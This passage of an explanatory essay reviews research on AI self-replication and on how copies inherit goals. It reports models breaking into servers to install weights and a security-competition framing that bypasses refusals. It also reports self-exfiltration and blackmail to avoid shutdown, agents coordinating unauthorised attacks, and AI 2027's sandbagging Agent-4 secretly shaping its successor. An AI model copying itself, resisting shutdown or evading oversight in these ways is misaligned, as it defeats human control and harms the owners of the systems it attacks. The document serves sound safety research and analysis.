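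This removes most of the risk of an accident, but somebody could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler thought such machines should be prohibited, though they considered other weapons a more pressing danger because they would be easier to build. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a safety study that would cover self-replicating machines, but the final law provided only for a study of molecular self-assembly.

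## Can today's AI systems copy themselves, and what goal would the copies have?

AI models have copied themselves from one computer to another, though no factory has yet built another factory by itself. To copy itself, a model has to get access to a second computer, transfer its weights there, install the software that runs them, and give the new copy its instructions.

Early tests covered only parts of this process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but the experimenters had given it direct access to the computer it copied itself to. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split the job into 86 tasks for *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in April 2025. They concluded that the five leading models they tested were not yet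 a credible threat, though the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model that can't do all the tasks in such a test probably can't replicate, but one that can do each separately might still fail to carry out the whole sequence.

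### A chain of copies

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, tested the whole replication sequence. They ran an AI agent on one computer and a website with a deliberate security flaw on another. They then told the agent to break into the second computer and install a complete working model on it. They counted an attempt as successful if the installed model answered requests.

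| Model | Weights it installed | Runs | Refused | Success when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 19% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 43 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 40 | 10% | 81% |
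| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 50 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 127 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 82 | 56% | 33% |

The Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The Claude and GPT models run only on servers their developers control, so an agent using one of them can't reach its own weights. The researchers gave these agents Qwen's weights to install instead.

Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Opus 4. Most of the improvement between them was in installing the model, because Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but seldom got a model running there.

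Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make copies. They started new runs from computers that an agent had set up, each time with a different target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of runs on the second target and, when it didn't refuse, in 6 per cent on the third. In a separate demonstration, they gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada. The model copied itself to the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

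An agent with a success rate of only 6 per cent could still copy itself repeatedly, because it can try again after each failure. If every attempt took an hour, an agent that kept trying would produce a new copy about every 17 hours, as long as it had enough targets.

Suitable targets would be hard to find outside the laboratory, however. The researchers told the agent where to find each target. The websites they built each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. In a real attack, an agent would have to find a vulnerable computer with powerful enough graphics chips and, for the largest model, room for 119 gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues think finding such computers is probably the main obstacle, since only a small fraction of internet servers have suitable chips.

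### Smaller models on cheaper machines

A model that could run on household devices could copy itself to far more machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026) explored this possibility for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

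They also bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them, because no single box had enough memory for it. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, the boxes together would produce about 34,000 tokens a day.

Zhou and Freeman then tested copying on eight cloud computers set up to imitate Android devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. The only open-weight model to complete every step was GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press report.

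In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical rate. They called this a rough estimate.

They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, it would take about nine weeks to grow from one device to two million. Kimwolf, an earlier network of hijacked machines, mostly cheap TV boxes, was roughly that size. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that a network of that size would have only as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips. It would also have to send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, which internet providers could detect.

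There would be no central point at which to shut down an AI model that copied itself between computers. Such a model could also work out how to run on an unfamiliar kind of device, whereas a conventional worm, a program that copies itself between computers, can run only on the kinds its author prepared it for.

### What the tests leave out

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate self-replication. His reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the target machines required no login, and the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

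Zhou and Freeman acknowledged that the missing login made their result an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it. It installed a different, 8-billion-parameter model on them. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, the blogger Saxton (2026) quotes their conclusion that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

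Part of the criticism does not apply to Palisade's experiment, because its agents had to break in, and the Qwen models installed their own weights and then made further copies. But those models needed data-centre chips. In neither experiment did a model small enough to run on household devices break into such devices, copy itself and repeat the process.

Both sets of researchers told their agents to spread, so they tested whether the models could replicate but learned little about whether they would choose to. The missing evidence about choice matters little for the danger from someone who deliberately releases an AI worm, since that person would give the same instruction. It matters much more for the fear that a model might escape on its own initiative.

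In experiments, how often models try to copy themselves depends on the situation researchers put them in. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves when given access to a computer cluster and put under operational pressure. They also cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training.

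The second result fits the argument that a machine will try to prevent changes to its goal, because the model copied itself when it had reason to expect such a change. But the researchers had deliberately created that expectation. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, even though models' success rates rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Models may still start to replicate unprompted as developers train them to pursue longer tasks, because an agent with a long task may do better if it can't be shut down.

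### What a copy inherits

In most stories about replicators, the goal is stored in one place. Williamson's humanoids have their Prime Directive, and von Neumann's automaton has a section of tape describing the device that does its job. An AI agent's goal instead depends on its weights, which contain the knowledge and habits it acquired in training; its instructions, which are usually ordinary text; and its memory, which is the record of its work so far and any notes it has kept.

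Copying only a model's weights gives the copy the same tendencies but no task. If someone copied the weights of a model that was managing a warehouse, the copy could manage a warehouse but would have no instructions to do so.

The Claude and GPT agents in Palisade's experiment passed on their task but did not copy themselves. When Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B, the new agent was a successor rather than a copy, because it had its parent's instructions but different training. It would presumably refuse much more often than its parent, since Qwen refused in 62 per cent of runs and Opus in 10 per cent. If Opus 4.6 had an aim of its own that wasn't in the instructions, its successor would not have inherited it.

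This makes it less clear what a model would gain by replicating in this way. A factory whose goal is to make metal can write "make metal" on any machine's tape. An AI model whose aims come mostly from training would first have to put them into words, and its successor might interpret those words differently. To preserve all its aims, a model would do better to copy its own weights, but a hosted model would have to obtain access to them first.

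In the chain from Canada to India, each copy received its parent's weights and the original instruction, unchanged. Each copy had to attack a different computer, so the researchers called every target "target-1" and made that name point to the next computer in the chain. Von Neumann solved the same problem by specifying the offspring's position relative to its parent. A lineage outside the laboratory would need its own way to identify the next machine.

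Weights and instructions can also conflict. Palisade instructed Qwen to break into a computer, but Qwen's training often led it to refuse this as unauthorised access. Qwen3.5-122B had the same weights throughout, but it refused in 62 per cent of runs on the first target, none on the second and 78 per cent on the third. The researchers used 22 versions of the instruction, so differences in wording may explain some of the variation. They found that presenting the task as a security competition or a safety test could get round the refusals.

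Selection would not make these refusals rarer in a lineage where every agent has the same weights and the same instruction. Whether an agent refuses is then partly a matter of chance, and the agents that comply don't pass on any greater willingness to their copies. But selection could remove refusals if agents sometimes reworded the instruction for their copies. Suppose one version in a million eliminates refusals, while agents refuse all the others 62 per cent of the time. The new version would spread about 2.6 times as fast and make up the majority after about 14 generations, without any change to the weights.

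Air and colleagues note that anyone can remove the safety training from an open-weight model by training it further, so a person who wanted more obedient copies could make them now.

Replicators would also have a reason to change their weights, because a smaller model can run on more machines. Air and colleagues suggest that a capable system might train a smaller model to imitate it, or substitute a different one. Each smaller successor might understand the shared goal less well than its parent.

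Saxton's home experiment is a modest example of the risk. He told a model with 1 billion parameters which three devices it could operate and gave it three rules. The model followed the rules but also tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One evening with one model doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows how a copy can receive an instruction intact and still carry it out wrongly.

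### When memory changes the goal

A copy can also inherit what its parent has learned, without any change to its weights. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, small models left their later copies notes on how to set up a model on a new machine. Nolan reports that success at this task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

Those notes helped with the means and had no obvious effect on the goal. But a note such as "skip the safety check, it wastes time" could pass from one copy to the next just as easily as a note about which software to install. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents that build up their own memories and tools can pick up unsafe shortcuts from those memories. In the agents it studied, reminders about safety and restrictions in the instructions gave only superficial protection.

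An agent may also drift from its goal during a single long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested this by giving agents a goal in their instructions and then exposing them to competing objectives in a simulated environment. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. An agent that has been doing something for a long time may therefore keep doing it even when it conflicts with the original instructions.

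The experiment used models from 2024 and followed individual agents, not lineages. Starting every copy with an empty memory would keep such drift from passing down a lineage, but it would also discard useful lessons. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, the notes nearly doubled the success rate. A lineage that kept its notes would therefore spread faster than one that discarded them, so selection would favour lineages in which drift can accumulate.

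Further training can also cause drift. Liu and colleagues found that models could become dishonest in unrelated areas when as little as 1 to 5 per cent of their training material was bad. A model that trained its successors on material from the internet would have to select that material very carefully. Hintze's evolving models had an easier task because each one trained on a single text.

### How many agents would it take?

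Whether copies last long enough to drift depends on whether they multiply faster than people remove them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of this. It counts an agent as new whether existing agents made it by copying, installed it using a different AI model, or recruited it when it was already running.

Let N be the number of agents. Suppose that each makes separate attempts to add more, that an attempt takes time τ and succeeds with probability q, and that a success adds κ agents on average. During each attempt, a fraction μ of the existing agents shut down, lose access or run out of resources. Then

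τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Whatever its size, the population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. For example, if each success adds one agent, Qwen3.6-27B's 33 per cent success rate would be enough for growth as long as fewer than a third of the agents disappeared in the time an attempt takes. However, that rate comes from very easy targets.

If all the agents work together on one attempt that succeeds with probability p(N) and adds κN agents, the equation is the same except that p(N) replaces q. A larger group can try more approaches and share what it finds, so its chance of success rises with its size.

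Crawley and Tanaka derive the increase by treating the attempt as a search through branching possibilities. They assume that each further step into the search solves the same fraction of the cases that remain, while the number of paths to explore multiplies. If the useful work a group can do is proportional to its size, then

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that somebody has already tested, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together. Growth balances losses when p(N) = μ/κ, which happens at a population of

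N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs a 20 per cent success rate to sustain itself. With β = 0.035, doubling the group eliminates only about 2.4 per cent of the remaining failures, so the group needs about 463 agents to reach that rate. A group of 400 would shrink and a group of 500 would grow, even though their agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who showed in the 1930s that goldfish can survive longer in groups than alone.

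The threshold could make a small escape less dangerous, since a few escaped agents would tend to die out. But it also means that a safety test on a small group can't show that a large one is safe. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published data on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. They recommend increasing populations gradually under controlled conditions and measuring how the success rate changes.

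The paper describes the model as a toy theory and doesn't claim that any real population is near a threshold. The threshold of 463 is not a forecast. It would be about 13,400 if β were half as large and 86 if β were twice as large.

The prediction of unlimited growth depends most on the assumption that each success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. This would be reasonable if breaking into a huge data centre gave every agent room to start another. If each success instead gave the group a fixed number of places, K, and a fraction μ of the agents were lost in each round, the population could never grow beyond K/μ. With 50 places and 10 per cent losses, it would stop at 500 or fewer. The model also assumes that suitable computers don't run out and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that the result could change if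 either assumption were false.

Another assumption is that the mix of agents stays the same as the population grows. This wouldn't hold for Palisade's hosted models. If a group of Opus 4.6 agents expanded by installing Qwen, a growing share of the group would be Qwen agents, whose success rate was 19 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for Opus. The population might then be unable to sustain itself even if its founders were above the threshold.

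The agents must also be willing to work together. Anthropic's experiments with conflicting instructions showed that identical weights don't guarantee this, but agents can sometimes cooperate without a common instruction. Crawley and Tanaka describe an incident at OpenAI in which agents set up a message board on the company's internal systems, shared the security flaws they had found, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. They shared an intermediate aim, which they had developed to obtain rewards. A growing population could acquire a shared goal in the same way, without inheriting it from the first agent or receiving it from anyone.

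## What can a story teach about the goals of real machines?

Nobody has observed highly capable machines copying themselves over many generations, so much of what people expect of them comes from fiction. A story can help answer questions about what a machine's instructions allow, but its events are invented and can't serve as observations.

### Stories as counterexamples

In "With Folded Hands", humanoid robots ordered to protect people follow the order and make their owners miserable. If the account is coherent, this one example is enough to refute the claim that a robot with that order cannot make people's lives worse. It doesn't matter that the humanoids are invented, because the claim is about everything the order permits. But the story doesn't show how many robots with that order would behave like the humanoids.

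A story can also expose an unstated assumption. In "Autofac", the people who programmed the factories seem to have assumed that they would be around to declare the emergency over. To continue the plot without them, the writer has to decide who else can order the factories to stop. A reader who notices that nobody can may find the same gap in a real design.

A story can teach us about the goals of real machines only if its outcome follows from the machines' instructions without the author forcing it. The love between two robots at the end of *R.U.R.* has no stated cause, so the play doesn't show that a lineage could recover that way. The factories in "Second Variety" learn to imitate people implausibly fast, but protecting soldiers with a wrist tab instead of a rule in the machines' goal would be a mistake even if the factories took a century.

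A philosopher could describe the humanoids' directive and its flaw in a paragraph, but De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) argue in *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* that a whole story has advantages. Stories and philosophical thought experiments both ask readers to imagine a hypothetical situation, but stories absorb readers more and stir their emotions. De Smedt and De Cruz think this, together with details that seem irrelevant, helps readers appreciate the consequences of an idea. From the directive alone in Williamson's story, for example, a reader could work out that the humanoids would stop people driving. It is harder to foresee that people would pretend to be happy because they feared the humanoids' surgery. That pretence would hide from the humanoids whether they had succeeded.

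*Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* draws the opposite conclusion from the same details. An experiment leaves out whatever might distort the result, and fiction puts it back in, so we should expect stories to bias readers more than thought experiments do. Readers of "With Folded Hands" may dislike the directive partly because they dislike small, black, identical robots. One way to check is to imagine a cheerful village nurse enforcing the directive instead. If it seems just as bad, the robots' appearance was not the reason readers disliked it.

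Dohrn (2016), in *Fiction and thought experiment*, doubts that fiction contributes anything reliable of its own. If readers understand a story through ordinary reasoning, that reasoning could often replace the story. If fiction contributes something special, that contribution may not be logically coherent. The first point seems right about the humanoids, since someone could have found the fault in their directive by analysis, but this is little help to a designer who hasn't thought to look for it.

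### Why a story is not evidence of what will happen

When Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, people often responded by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He called this generalising from fictional evidence, a term that LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces to a talk he gave in 2003. He sets out the objection in full in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

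Stories are poor forecasts partly because a novelist has to choose what happens. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 20 per cent, but a novelist has to decide which weapon a character carries and which door they walk through. Each added detail makes the scene more vivid but the whole sequence of events less probable.

Yudkowsky also thinks that most of the work in forecasting is finding the possibilities worth considering. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis. If the plot of *The Matrix* starts at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, it needs 98 bits to reach 1 to 4, and only nine more to reach 128 to 1. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is treating the plot as worth considering without the first 98 bits of evidence.

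According to Yudkowsky, people who make this mistake treat the film like a historical case from some other planet, even though they don't believe it is true. He did the same when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to suggest that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was arguing about a person who didn't exist.

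His argument rules out using a story to estimate how likely something is. It is a much weaker objection to using one as a counterexample, to show only that something is possible. But even people who use stories only this way will tend to examine the possibilities that writers like and neglect the rest.

In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity, and they hope for freedom from work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing one another. They also hope for power over others but fear that the machines will turn against them. In each pair, whether the hope or the fear comes true depends largely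 on people staying in control.

The number of stories that express a fear is a poor measure of how well supported it is, because writers borrow from one another and a machine uprising makes a good plot.

Plots also distort how lineages behave. An opponent with a single will is easier to write, so the drifting probes in *Universal Paperclips* have an emperor, even though they went wrong separately. A plot also usually needs a visible turning point, but in Hintze's experiment the copied story lost its words gradually over 300 steps, with no single step where it went wrong.

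A story also needs characters who can still act, so fiction probably exaggerates how long people would be able to intervene. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that films rarely show humanity suddenly dying out, which may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots but is less fun to watch.

However, fiction leaves out most of the failures that come to nothing. Most damaged replicators would be unable to reproduce, but *Code of the Lifemaker* would have no plot if its damaged ship built nothing. Readers therefore see the accident that produced a civilisation but can't tell how rare it was.

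### A scenario written as a forecast

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The company trained Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. It also tried to train Agent-4 to be honest, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, its training methods could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and has almost no concern for what people want.

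The scenario describes specifically how copies share a goal. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because this happens all the time in their work. The collective does try to preserve itself, for the same reasons that human organisations do. The collective resembles Shulman's superorganisms, but the copies' loyalty comes from training large groups of them to succeed together.

Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, Agent-5, which is supposed to follow the company's rules. Agent-4 wants Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead, but its own habits conflict and it can't tell which are its real goals. It avoids most of the problem by giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which is the same solution as writing "my parent's factory stands here" on a copy's tape.

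The other AI systems notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety research, as though it had been holding back. A committee then votes on whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the machines eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down.

Some objections to fiction also apply to *AI 2027*. The vote is a visible turning point at which people can still act, although Agent-4 already runs the company's cybersecurity and might have prevented a shutdown. The scenario also states that 300,000 fast researchers are enough to solve the successor problem, but having a character solve a technical problem in a story doesn't show that it can be solved.

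According to the foreword to *AI 2027*, its writers began with the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. A note adds that they found the second ending harder to write because they were trying to steer it to a good outcome. The first ending, which they did not steer this way, is therefore closer to a forecast, and the second shows what a good outcome might require.

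A scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time can still be unlikely as a whole. If it has 20 steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all 20 are right is about 0.08 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They explored many other branches, and their median dates for the arrival of such AI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

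Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario before its publication and concluded that AI would take longer to match the best human programmers. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow progress. The scenario seemed far-fetched to them then, but a year later they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

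### How the dated forecasts have done

Unlike most stories, *AI 2027* contains dated predictions that people can check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on the numerical forecasts was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85 per cent. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of American rivals, but the real lead seemed to be two months at most.

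The scenario's writers graded their own forecasts, and the result depends on the method of averaging. It is 58 to 66 per cent when the forecasts are grouped by category and 75 per cent when they are averaged individually, though seven of the 15 were about computing power. Some of the wording was also hard to grade. One reader pointed out that the scenario didn't specify how often "frequently updated" models would be updated.

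By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the speed of AI progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. At 75 per cent, from mid-2027 a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The scenario's least accurate prediction was how prominent AI would be in a survey of the public. It also appeared to be wrong that China would have merged its AI projects. According to the update, Anthropic and OpenAI had probably not reached the predicted level of security, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents.

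These results make the scenario more credible as a forecast of how fast AI improves. They are weak evidence about its account of goals, because hardly any of the graded predictions concern what goals an AI system would have or whether it would design its successor to serve them. Even if Agent-4 arrived on schedule, it could still build the successor its makers asked for.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant of an earlier scenario, with two competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. The original had one dominant system in the United States, which suits a plot. The closer race matters for the machines' goals because each system's plans would depend on similarly strong rivals whose goals it didn't choose.

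### A story that is not meant as evidence

Yudkowsky, who had warned against using fiction as evidence, later used a story himself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe an AI called Sable that secretly copies itself out of the company that built it, gathers money and helpers, and releases an engineered disease, and in the end everybody dies. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one route among many. They think the ending is much easier to predict than the route, just as we can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without knowing its moves.

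This avoids the fallacy, because they don't offer the story as proof. But the story therefore can't support their main claim, which is that practically every route leads to the same outcome if people build such a machine with present methods. We know that the beginner will lose at chess because people have played a great many games, but nobody has yet faced a machine like this. The claim has to rest on the arguments in the rest of the book. A story in which the company catches Sable in its first week would show just as well that one route is conceivable.

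### When machines read the stories

A language model learns from text, including text about AI. *AI 2027* says a newly trained model can simulate many kinds of author, and suggests that this is how science-fiction clichés enter the behaviour of real systems. If so, a story could affect a machine's goals even if it predicted them poorly.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, including fiction about evil machines. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

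The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, with one good and one bad answer to choose from. In one question, based on Agent-4's plan for its successor, the assistant can either train its successor to adopt the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions. The table gives the share of bad answers.

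| What the model read about AI | Questions like the invented documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affects a model's answers. But the filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so the second row doesn't show how much novels contribute. Extra examples of bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none on the unfamiliar questions.

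Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI gave bad answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to such behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training.

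The researchers also rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast AI companion. Models trained on these novels did much worse on the test than models trained on the invented documents. Much of the novels' text was scenery and plot, and their settings were far from the situations in the test. So the fall from 45 to 9 per cent came from documents written to match the subject of the questions, though some of them took the form of science fiction.

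The models were also small, and they only had to choose between two answers, which is much easier than carrying out a long task. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each version, and they left out some of the later training that leading companies use.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic has reported a similar effect in much larger models. In 2025 it tested models in an invented situation where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 per cent of trials.

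In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and concluded that safety training had covered ordinary chats but not situations where the model acts by itself. In those situations, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They thought it had most likely learned this expectation from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

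They then trained models on new stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, but they reduced misbehaviour significantly. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller model, the advantage of this training lasted through later training by trial and error.

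These stories seem to have worked better than the ones Tice and colleagues tried. Kutasov and colleagues used more capable models, wrote stories around a detailed set of principles, and got their largest reported reduction by adding other documents. Tice and colleagues suggested that their own models might be too small to apply lessons from gentle stories to high-stakes decisions.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas was more efficient than training it on stories. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Examples of the model simply behaving well in situations like the tests were much less effective. The researchers concluded that it helps to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

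The news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't establish this, because Kutasov and colleagues did not compare a model trained on science fiction with one that wasn't, and the success of good stories doesn't prove that bad ones caused the problem. In October, Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause. It also noted that later Claude models, almost all of which score perfectly on the blackmail test, may have been trained on descriptions of the test.

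If stories do shape a model's expectations, they shape those of every copy, because all the copies have the same weights. Companies that train on much of the same web text might also produce different models with similar expectations, even though nobody gave the models a common instruction.

The evidence gives novelists little reason to stop writing about dangerous machines. In the one controlled comparison, adding accounts of AIs behaving badly to a model's training text had little effect on its behaviour. Adding accounts of AIs behaving well improved it a great deal, even though the model was also trained on all the usual text about AI. In many of these helpful accounts, an AI considers deceiving people or taking power and decides against it.
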